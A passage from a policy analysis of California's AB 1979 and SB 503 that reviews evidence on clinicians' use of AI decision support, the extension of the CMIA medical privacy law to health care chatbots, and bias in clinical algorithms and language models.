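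Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared care with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. The study was by Penda and OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model. Clinical officers with AI Consult kept more complete records and made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. A later randomized trial in the same clinics, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a nearly identical tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

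Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase, so the trial does not show whether patients benefited. Experts who reviewed the documentation of 2,000 visits rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. An independent review of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, found no causal link to the tool.

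The officers were free to accept, change or ignore the advice, a freedom that AB 1979 protects. An expert panel examined 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered the officers' responses justified in 28.4 percent of cases.

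Some of these officers may have had good reasons that weren't recorded. Even so, the result shows that overriding sound advice can hurt patients. It may not apply directly to California, where clinicians have different training and more support. One of the researchers says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that richer health systems need their own evaluations.

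Specialists in wealthy countries also discount AI advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them by one standard measure. Seeing its output did not improve their readings on average, because they gave it too little weight. The AI's advice helped most when its prediction was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and it made their readings worse when its prediction was uncertain.

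### When AI alone scores higher

Requiring clinicians' judgment might make care worse if they both follow bad advice and reject good advice. This possibility drew attention after a 2024 study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 physicians were each given up to six written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) calls the most remarkable finding.

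One possible reason was that the physicians didn't know how to use a chatbot well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore tested a version of GPT-4 set up to assess a case, compare its view with the physician's and point out where the two differed. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 US physicians. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 percent. Those who gave their own opinion first averaged 75 percent before seeing the AI's and 82 percent afterward. This setup closed most of the gap between the physicians and the AI, which averaged 87 percent on its own. The AI's remaining lead was too small to rule out chance.

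Newer models have not removed the problem. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues extended their 2025 paper, *First, do NOHARM*, with a trial from April 2026. In the trial, 101 US generalist physicians each worked on six written cases based on real requests for specialist advice. They did two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. AI improved their treatment plans, but the physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone.

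The transcripts suggest why. Physicians exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case with the model and often left out appropriate steps it had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or the model's suggestions alone. Physicians therefore contributed useful steps that the model had missed, which is a reason to improve how the two work together before removing either.

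In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three coauthors argued in the medical journal JAMA that once AI consistently outperforms people at a task, human checking is likely to make the results worse (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They cited an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved results where people alone had outperformed AI, but where AI had been better, the pair did worse than AI alone. Two of the four authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and has a stake in OpenAI.

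The essay cites a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. Under AB 1979, a clinic could not let software choose such doses on its own. If the result holds up, that rule would leave patients with weeks of poorly controlled blood sugar unless the clinic found a way for a prescriber to approve changes quickly.

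Most of the evidence is less direct, as the essay acknowledges. In a written case, the AI doesn't have to question a frightened patient, notice that he is short of breath or decide which test to order. Everett and colleagues' cases, for example, supplied the history, examination and laboratory results. Average scores can also hide rare but serious errors. Wu and colleagues tested 20 prominent language models and four specialized medical tools, and found that applying the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 percent of cases for the best system and 24.6 percent for the worst. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent, so refusing AI advice is not necessarily safer.

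These studies support a worry about AB 1979's ban on independent performance by AI, but only for narrow tasks that researchers have measured well, such as adjusting a dose. They do not show that AI could safely take over a whole clinic visit. The worry will probably grow, because several of the trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and newer models are far better.

### Using less human review without removing it

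Hospitals can choose a level of checking between everything and nothing. The Swedish MASAI trial tested one such approach on 105,934 women who attended breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, software in the AI group gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

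Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after the last screening did not detect them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it ruled out any increase above 18 percent. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms were equally common in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent less reading, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

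In the MASAI trial, the AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers. The trial is stronger evidence than any of the written-case trials because it followed real women and counted cancers. However, it tested the whole arrangement and did not separately measure how radiologists behaved when the software was wrong. The lesson for hospitals is that where they use human review matters more than how much they use. The arrangement would probably satisfy AB 1979, since a licensed radiologist makes every reading.

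### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians who are free to reject AI advice may still gradually lose the skill to know when they should. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. Doctors there began using AI that highlights possible growths on the video during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations the doctors performed without AI before they started using it with those they performed without it afterwards.

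Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations without AI before the change and in 22.4 percent afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

A comparison of two periods cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed between them. The doctors may have been busier in the second period, for instance, or their patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

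In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a study designed from the start to address the question. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

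| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, so the doctors had not lost skill or clearly gained any. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, is more optimistic.

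The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to, because their plausible ranges overlap. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (plausible range 0.53 to 0.89). In Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after doctors stopped using AI were 0.95 times their earlier level (0.82 to 1.11). The Norwegian doctors performed an average of about 134 examinations each with AI, which may be too few to change habits. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Loss of skill is a risk hospitals should watch for, but these studies don't establish that it usually happens.

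### What makes review better

Asking clinicians to record their own opinion before they see the AI's is a popular suggestion. It should keep them from anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer they see. The evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients. A review of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes, also found better results when clinicians considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

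Everett and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the AI's second opinion partly reflected the physician's answers. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to produce its own diagnoses before considering the physician's. Even so, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of these cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first, without the physician's answers. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to keep the clinician's answer from the software until the software has produced its own.

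There is better evidence for showing clinicians how uncertain the advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial with 72 physicians, all trained in AI, and six written cases. ChatGPT-5.1 supplied the advice, and the researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a red, yellow or green light. The rating and light were based on the average rating from three different language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

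This is the clearest evidence that a design change can reduce automation bias, but the physicians saw both kinds of warning together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Also, if the three models make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light beside wrong advice and may trust that advice more than if there had been no light.

Training alone appears insufficient to protect physicians from wrong AI advice. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course made the drop smaller. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that physicians may benefit more from AI if they are also trained to use it, but resisting bad advice is a different skill from benefiting from good advice.

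Hospitals have long worried about alert overload, in which staff see so many warnings that they start to dismiss them unread. Penda color-coded its alerts to limit interruptions, so that officers would not have to stop for every minor comment. The Kenyan officers still often failed to follow even red alerts that experts considered sound, which suggests that having fewer alerts doesn't guarantee attention, though it may be necessary. The trials described here did not compare frequent alerts with rare ones.

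Reviewing drafts can work well when mistakes are visible on the page. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Omissions were harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. This is a serious weakness of human review, since omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice.

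### What a hospital could count as reasonable steps

Because AB 1979 leaves "reasonable steps" undefined, the following suggestions are inferences from the experiments.

A hospital could start by measuring each tool's error rate on its own patients, then review samples of decisions in which clinicians followed the advice and decisions in which they overrode it. Penda's expert panel is a model for this review. A hospital that counted only overrides or only accepted errors might misjudge its clinicians as stubborn or gullible. The hospital should not use the review to punish clinicians for disagreeing with the tool.

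How much time a clinic allows is probably the easiest thing for a licensing board to check. Physicians in the study by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each difficult case. Routine decisions take less time, but this research offers little support for scheduling fifteen seconds to review a complex treatment recommendation. For such decisions, the clinic could also have clinicians enter a brief opinion before they see the AI's advice, without giving the AI access to it. The trials don't show that this makes clinicians more accurate, but it would preserve a second independent opinion and give the clinic a record that someone had exercised judgment.

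A hospital could ask vendors to show how uncertain each recommendation is, and test whether the recommendations marked as uncertain are wrong more often. Relying on explanations or citations alone would be unwise, because physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study readily gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A training course would be sensible, but would offer weak protection on its own. For skills such as colonoscopy, which doctors sometimes perform without AI, the hospital could track their unaided results and arrange extra practice if these decline.

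None of these steps helps a patient whom the software never flags. A hospital that uses a deterioration score could avoid cutting back ordinary nursing rounds and regularly review the records of patients who became seriously ill despite low scores. For a radiology triage tool, it could set a maximum waiting time for scans that the software does not flag, so that a missed bleed does not stay at the bottom of the queue.

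## How AB 1979 extends medical privacy law to health chatbots

Many people now share their symptoms and test results with an AI system without involving a clinician. The other half of AB 1979 limits what companies may do with that information by amending sections 56.05 and 56.06 of the Civil Code, part of the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA), California's medical privacy law. From January 1, 2027, a company that offers a "health care chatbot" must keep medical information as confidential as a doctor must. The amendments set no standard for the chatbot's advice.

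### What HIPAA leaves out

The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), binds healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them, such as billing companies. Its protection depends on who holds the data. HIPAA limits what a hospital may do with a patient's thyroid results, for example. If the patient uploads a copy to a chatbot, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but generally not the chatbot company's, because the company isn't working for the hospital. If the hospital had hired the company to run a chatbot for its patients, HIPAA would normally bind the company as a contractor.

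California's general consumer privacy law may still apply to the uploaded copy. But that law mostly lets a business sell an adult's personal data until the person objects, whereas the CMIA requires permission first.

### The health products of 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, as a separate section of its chatbot where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) promised extra encryption and said OpenAI would keep health conversations separate from other chats. The company's help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, said it did not train its foundation models on health chats, files or memories. If users raised a health topic in ordinary ChatGPT, it would suggest moving to the Health section, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026).

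That separation lasted about six months. On July 23, OpenAI began opening the health features to US users generally. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that users could connect Apple Health and supported medical records, and said that more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT every week. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) reported that ChatGPT can now use the connected information in everyday conversations.

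OpenAI's privacy promise also changed. The January promise covered everything a user said in the Health section. The July promise, as reported by the technology news site CMOtech, is that OpenAI does not use connected records, Apple Health data or conversations that draw on them to train its foundation models or target advertising. It may not cover a conversation in which a user types in symptoms without connecting any data.

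Anthropic also announced a health product in 2026, Claude for Health Care, as did Microsoft with Copilot Health. According to the California State Assembly's floor analysis, the developers said either that their tools do not diagnose or treat patients or that the consumer features help people prepare for appointments. Bonta considered such companies' "voluntary commitments" on privacy insufficient. Unlike a statute, such a commitment can usually be changed by the company for data it collects in the future.

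### Why the bill created a new category

Bonta first thought that the CMIA already covered these products. Since 2013, section 56.06 has treated a business as a provider of health care if it offers consumers software "designed to maintain medical information" so they can manage that information. Her early text only clarified that managing information includes querying a medical history, summarizing a doctor's notes and organizing lab results. Legislators dropped this language in April, but GovBuddy's summary of the bill still describes a version of it.

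The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the clarification would fail because the existing law was circular. The CMIA defines medical information as information that a provider, insurer, drug company or contractor holds, or that comes from one of them. When a user types her symptoms into an app, the information comes from her, so if the company isn't already a provider, what it stores is not medical information, and storing it doesn't make the company a provider. The committee replaced Bonta's text with a rule that names health care chatbots.

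The problem was probably smaller than the committee believed. Records that a chatbot imports from a hospital come from a provider, so they were already medical information under the old definition. It was less clear whether the definition covered symptoms that users type in, but even there Bonta had some support. In 2020 the state's attorney general obtained $250,000 from Glow, which makes a fertility app, to settle claims that included CMIA violations. The legislature didn't name reproductive health apps in the act until three years later.

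The California Supreme Court added more support on May 14, 2026, when it decided *J.M. v. Illuminate Education, Inc* (reproduced by FindLaw), a case about a school software company. The justices noted that lawmakers in 2013 had in mind people with diabetes recording their glucose levels in an app, which is information users enter themselves. The court did not have to decide whether such entries count, so the new category still removes an argument a chatbot company could have made.

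### The definition

A health care chatbot is a generative AI system that has a natural language interface, gives adaptive and human-like responses, "is marketed as facilitating or supporting health services to a consumer", and uses the consumer's health or wellness information to facilitate or support such a service. The consumer may have typed the information in or given the chatbot access to it, or the chatbot may have collected, generated or inferred it.

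Section 56.06 adds the condition that the business must offer the chatbot so that the individual can manage their information, or for the diagnosis, treatment or management of a medical condition. In the Illuminate case, the court applied nearly the same words in the older provisions and ruled for the software company because its platform held students' medical information for a different purpose, which was to help schools plan the students' education.

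Parikh, Winetroub and colleagues (2026), in *CMIA data breach standard clarified by California Supreme Court*, expect fitness apps and wellness platforms to use the ruling in their defence. The company behind a chatbot that plans workouts could argue that the chatbot helps people exercise and does not manage a medical condition. But the chatbot provision is easier to satisfy than the older ones in one respect, because it omits their condition that a business maintain medical information in order to make it available on request.

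A business that meets these conditions counts as a provider of health care only under the CMIA. It doesn't gain a licence to practise or become a clinic for the purposes of AB 1979's rules on clinical decisions.

### A symptom checker, a rash and a health mode

For example, an app might advertise itself as a way to find out what is causing your symptoms, and use a language model to ask about them in conversation and suggest likely causes. This app would meet every condition, and its purpose is diagnosis. A small-print disclaimer that it does not give medical advice would probably not help the company, since people download the app for its advertised use. An older symptom checker that leads users through a fixed questionnaire is not generative AI, so the new category excludes it, though the 2013 provision may still apply.

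Suppose a man photographs a rash and asks a general chatbot what it is, and the chatbot uses his health information to answer in a human-like way. If the company advertises the chatbot for writing and coding and never mentions health, the chatbot does not meet the marketing condition, and AB 1979 does not protect him, however detailed the medical answer is. The same photograph would have been medical information if he had sent it to the symptom checker.

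A general chatbot with an advertised health mode is the hardest of these cases and the most important commercially. The definition applies to a "system", but the law does not specify whether that means the whole product or only the health feature. When ChatGPT Health was a separate section, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the CMIA would apply only there. Since July, however, ChatGPT can draw on connected records in any conversation. If the system is all of ChatGPT, the man's question about his rash is covered even though he has connected no records, but if it is only the connected feature, his question is covered only when ChatGPT draws on his records.

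The wider reading fits the July product better because OpenAI now presents ChatGPT itself as a way for users to understand their health. The company could reply that it offers ChatGPT mainly for other purposes. A court might then apply the CMIA only to health conversations, which would be sensible but would require OpenAI to identify which conversations are about health.

A late change in wording makes it harder for companies to avoid the definition. The April draft covered chatbots marketed as "facilitating" health services. By July, according to the Medical Board of California's August analysis, the text read "facilitating or supporting". In January, OpenAI had described its product as "supporting, not replacing, care from clinicians". That wording reassures doctors and suggests that the company isn't practising medicine, but it now also helps show that the product meets the marketing condition.

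AB 1979 doesn't define "marketed". The CMIA defines "marketing" for its limits on how providers use patient data, but that definition excludes messages that no third party pays for. If it applied to AB 1979, a company's advertisements for its own chatbot would not count as marketing, and the new category would cover almost nothing. A court would surely give "marketed" its ordinary meaning and look at advertisements, app store descriptions and launch announcements.

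A company could also let its chatbot keep answering health questions but stop advertising that it does. A company with a general chatbot that people already consult about their health might lose little by doing this. It would lose much more if it wanted users to connect their medical records, because it has to invite them to do so. The law is therefore likely to work best on the products Bonta had in mind. At a June hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), she described her target as chatbots that "seek to access" people's medical records.

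### Which information counts

AB 1979 follows two earlier laws that brought consumer apps under the CMIA. Each covered apps and websites marketed as facilitating a particular type of care and treated the businesses offering them as providers. Both laws also added the apps' data by name to the definition of medical information, which AB 1979 does not do.

| Law | Products covered | Data named as medical information? |
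|---|---|---|
| AB 2089 (2022) | Mental health apps and websites | Yes |
| AB 254 (2023) | Reproductive and sexual health apps and websites | Yes |
| AB 1979 (2026) | Health care chatbots | No |

"Health care chatbot information" is defined broadly to include wellness data and anything the chatbot infers, but the definition is used only to determine what counts as a health care chatbot. The CMIA's duties apply to "medical information", meaning identifiable information about a patient's medical history, mental or physical condition, or treatment. The committee's April draft already had this gap, so it was not a mistake made in the last days of the session.

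The omission shouldn't matter for most health data. Once a chatbot company counts as a provider, the information it holds meets the definition's requirement about who holds the data. Information about a rash, a blood pressure reading or diabetes inferred from lab results plainly concerns a physical condition. The committee evidently expected this result, since its only objection to the old law was that the companies were not providers.

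Coverage of inferred wellness data is less certain. Suppose a chatbot concludes from a woman's step counts and late-night messages that she sleeps badly and is under stress. The company could call this lifestyle information and argue that legislators had twice named an app's data in the definition but did not this time, and that courts presume such differences are deliberate. In the Illuminate case, the justices reasoned this way about the words "customer" and "consumer" in another privacy law.

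The woman's lawyer would answer that poor sleep and stress are conditions in the ordinary sense, and that under the same decision, laws that give people a remedy should be read broadly. Her argument is stronger when the chatbot has drawn a conclusion about her health, but weak for goals and tastes, such as a plan to run a marathon or a preference for vegetarian recipes.

Companies could also dispute two other phrases. A "patient" is a person who received health care services from a provider, and a company may argue that it supplies only information. Another subdivision requires confidentiality for medical information "disclosed to the business", which doesn't naturally describe a conclusion the chatbot reached by itself. Neither argument seems strong. Accepting the first would also remove much of the protection for personal health records that the legislature added in 2007 and 2013. Even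 if the second were right, a separate rule subjects a chatbot business to all of the CMIA's requirements for providers. Adding chatbot information to the definition would settle all of these points.

### What a covered company may do with the data

Section 56.10, which Santa Clara County's *California Civil Code* reproduces, sets the basic rule that a provider may not disclose medical information about a patient without authorization unless an exception applies. Some exceptions require disclosure, so a chatbot company must hand over a conversation when a court orders it to. Others only allow disclosure, for example to a clinician who is treating the patient.

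The CMIA also forbids a provider to intentionally share, sell, use for marketing or "otherwise use" medical information for any purpose not necessary to provide health care services, unless the patient expressly authorizes it. Without that authorization, a chatbot company could not sell a list of users who asked about infertility, or use a man's questions about his heart to target ads to him. Training a future model on his conversations would probably also need his authorization, because the chatbot can answer him without that training. If courts agree, the CMIA will require part of what OpenAI now promises voluntarily, and it may require more for symptoms that users type.

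If a drug company pays for a chatbot to recommend its allergy pill to users who mention hay fever, the recommendation is marketing. A recommendation for the chatbot company's own premium plan is not marketing if no outsider pays for the message. Messages tailored to people with a chronic and seriously debilitating or life-threatening condition are an exception. A third party may pay for these if they inform patients about treatment options and help them keep to a prescribed treatment. Each message must disclose the payment and its source in at least 14-point type and let the patient opt out through a toll-free number. A chatbot company could probably use this exception, because the CMIA treats it as a provider.

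A user can authorize other uses, but the CMIA requires a signature that serves no other purpose, so accepting general terms of service is not enough. Section 56.37, which appears in Legalfina's *Section § 56.35*, bars providers from requiring patients to sign an authorization as a condition of receiving care. A company that refused to answer health questions until users agreed to the sale of their data would very likely violate this rule. The section also makes most waivers of the CMIA's protections unenforceable.

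### Penalties and private claims

AB 1979 creates no new penalties. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, confirms that the existing penalties now extend to chatbot businesses. The table gives the amounts for a company, but licensed professionals face lower limits for some first and second violations.

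| Violation | Who can bring the claim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent release of confidential information | The person concerned | $1,000 without proof of harm, plus any actual damages |
| Unlawful use or disclosure that causes economic loss or personal injury | The patient | Compensation, up to $3,000 in punitive damages, up to $1,000 in attorney's fees, and costs |
| Negligent disclosure | Public prosecutors | Up to $2,500 per violation |
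| Knowing and willful misuse | Public prosecutors | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Knowing or willful misuse for financial gain | Public prosecutors | Up to $250,000 per violation, plus the proceeds |

A violation that causes a patient economic loss or personal injury is also a misdemeanor. Prosecutors, including the attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys, can seek civil penalties, but the money goes to the state or local government, not to the patient. If a company deliberately sells a user's data and she can't show a loss or injury, her own claim is uncertain because the $1,000 award is for negligent release. Her lawyer would have to argue that selling the data without checking for her authorization was at least negligent.

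The $1,000 award matters most after a data breach, when thousands of people can sue together. Lower courts used to require proof that an unauthorized person had viewed the records, which victims could seldom provide. The California Supreme Court rejected that rule in the Illuminate case and held that confidentiality is breached when the information is "exposed to a significant risk of unauthorized access ...". The court reasoned in part that criminals may use AI to exploit stolen records without anyone looking at them.

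If a chatbot company negligently exposed the health conversations of a million Californians, the awards could in theory reach $1 billion. The court doubted that the legislature intended $4 billion in liability if a thief stole a computer holding four million patients' records and wiped it without knowing what was there. Courts must therefore consider the form, length and extent of the breach and what the company did to limit it. Hackers who deliberately copy a chatbot's conversation logs create a much clearer risk than a thief who wants the hardware.

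The CMIA offers a defence against the $1,000 awards only to organizations that HIPAA covers. A hospital may qualify if it had taken proper precautions and the information went only to another HIPAA-covered organization, which returned or destroyed it. A chatbot company outside HIPAA can't use this defence, even if its security was just as good.

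## How SB 503 deals with bias in clinical AI

Clinicians see AI advice one patient at a time, so they can't easily tell whether a tool makes more mistakes for Black patients than for white ones. Finding that pattern requires comparing results across many patients, and SB 503 gives that work to the companies that make clinical AI and to the hospitals and practices that use it. Senator Weber Pierson's bill was inspired by a 2023 report from California's reparations task force, which studied the lasting effects of slavery. The task force found that a widely used healthcare algorithm led to fewer referrals of Black patients to programs offering extra care.

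### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, they use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. It compared the scores and health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctors to consider whether the program would help.

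If the algorithm's score treated Black and white patients alike, patients from both groups with the same score would be equally sick on average. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same priority.

The algorithm was biased because its developer had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care and treated cost as a measure of need. It did not use race as an input. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. A patient who can't get to a specialist has no specialist's bill, so software that predicts bills rates that patient as less needy. A developer who checked only how well the algorithm predicted cost would have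 found little wrong.

The researchers estimated the effect on patients by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until those at the margin were equally healthy, according to *Research Insights*, a summary by the research foundation NIHCM. This raised Black patients' share of the people selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Like the health systems, the researchers assumed that the sickest patients should come first. They did not test who would benefit most from the program.

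Changing the algorithm's target removed most of the bias. *SB 503*, Weber Pierson's fact sheet on her bill, puts the reduction at more than 80 percent. The researchers measured the bias by how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than white patients with the same score. The fact sheet wrongly describes the algorithm's maker as a language model company, but the product was a conventional risk model that used insurance claims. Its developer could correct it by choosing a better target, whereas a general language model has no single medical target to replace.

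Other kinds of bias need different remedies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025) describes a 2007 calculator that estimated whether a woman could safely give birth vaginally after a cesarean. It gave Black and Latino women lower chances of success than similar white women. Because the calculator used race and ethnicity as inputs, its makers could remove them. That remedy would not have fixed the cost algorithm. When a group is missing from the training data, the developer needs more data.

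Developers can also define fairness in more than one way. They could aim for patients with the same score to be equally sick whatever their group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, or for the tool to select the same share of each group. When one group is sicker than another, a tool generally can't do both. SB 503 doesn't specify which measure to use, so developers will have to explain their choice.

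### Bias in medical language models

The 2026 review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the largest recent test of bias in language models. Omar and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, changing patient details such as race, income, housing and sexual orientation but not the clinical facts. They collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models.

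All nine models changed their advice when the patient's label changed. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black or homeless than for the reference group. Patients labelled as having high incomes got more recommendations for advanced imaging. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

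Unnecessary care can harm patients. An invasive procedure carries risks, and a psychiatric referral can distract from the illness that brought the patient in. But a hospital would have to show that such advice had an adverse effect before calling it a biased impact under SB 503. The income finding raises a different problem because neither income nor housing is a protected characteristic under the law. If a model recommended fewer scans for poor patients, SB 503 would cover the pattern only if it also followed race or another listed trait.

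Bias also differs between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, published in 2025, tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Baichuan and Ernie, on four kinds of clinical task. Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave out ethnic minorities when generating teaching cases. A hospital that switches models therefore can't assume that its old test results still apply.

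*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review of earlier studies, found that bias by gender and race was especially common. In one of those studies, GPT-3.5-turbo predicted death rates of 56.5 percent for white patients and up to 62.3 percent for Black patients. The studies measured bias in too many different ways to calculate an average effect. Some studies reduced bias by rewording the instructions to the model or applying correction algorithms, but the review recommends that such methods be validated before hospitals rely on them.

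*Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* notes that research has concentrated on race and on differences between men and women. Hospitals therefore have less guidance on other groups. Omar and colleagues tested models alone on written cases, and did not measure how clinicians would have used the advice or how patients would have fared. Their work is good evidence that a label can change the advice, but it does not show how many patients are harmed. Several of the models in these studies are now old, which is another reason to test the product a hospital plans to use.

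### The duties of developers and deployers

SB 503 adds section 22758 to the Business and Professions Code (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 503*, 2026). It defines a developer as anyone who creates or substantially changes a clinical decision support system for commercial or public use, and a deployer as a health facility, clinic, physician's office or group practice that uses such a system. The section imposes four main duties.

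| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased impacts | Both | No set interval |
| Make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk | Developer | No set interval |
| Supply a statement of intended uses and risks, with supporting documentation | Developer | On request or at the initial sale, whichever is earlier, and after material updates |
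| Monitor the system and take reasonable and proportionate steps to mitigate the risk | Deployer | "Regularly" |

A biased impact is an adverse effect on a person, including worse access to care, quality of care or outcomes, that is based on a protected characteristic. SB 503 takes its list of characteristics from the Unruh Civil Rights Act, California's main law against discrimination by businesses. The list includes race, color, sex, disability, sexual orientation, primary language and immigration status. It does not include age, although Holland & Knight gives age as an example. Courts have sometimes applied the Unruh Act to traits it doesn't name, but SB 503 covers only characteristics "listed" in the Act. A sepsis tool that performs badly for elderly patients may therefore be outside this section, though federal rules prohibit age discrimination in much of healthcare.

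The last three duties apply only to systems identified under the first. A developer that makes no serious effort to look for a reasonably foreseeable risk breaks the first duty, so it can't then argue that it owes its customers no documents because it never identified its product as risky. A hospital can also identify the risk itself. It could then reasonably demand the documents from the developer, because the section refers to systems identified by developers and deployers without distinguishing between the two.

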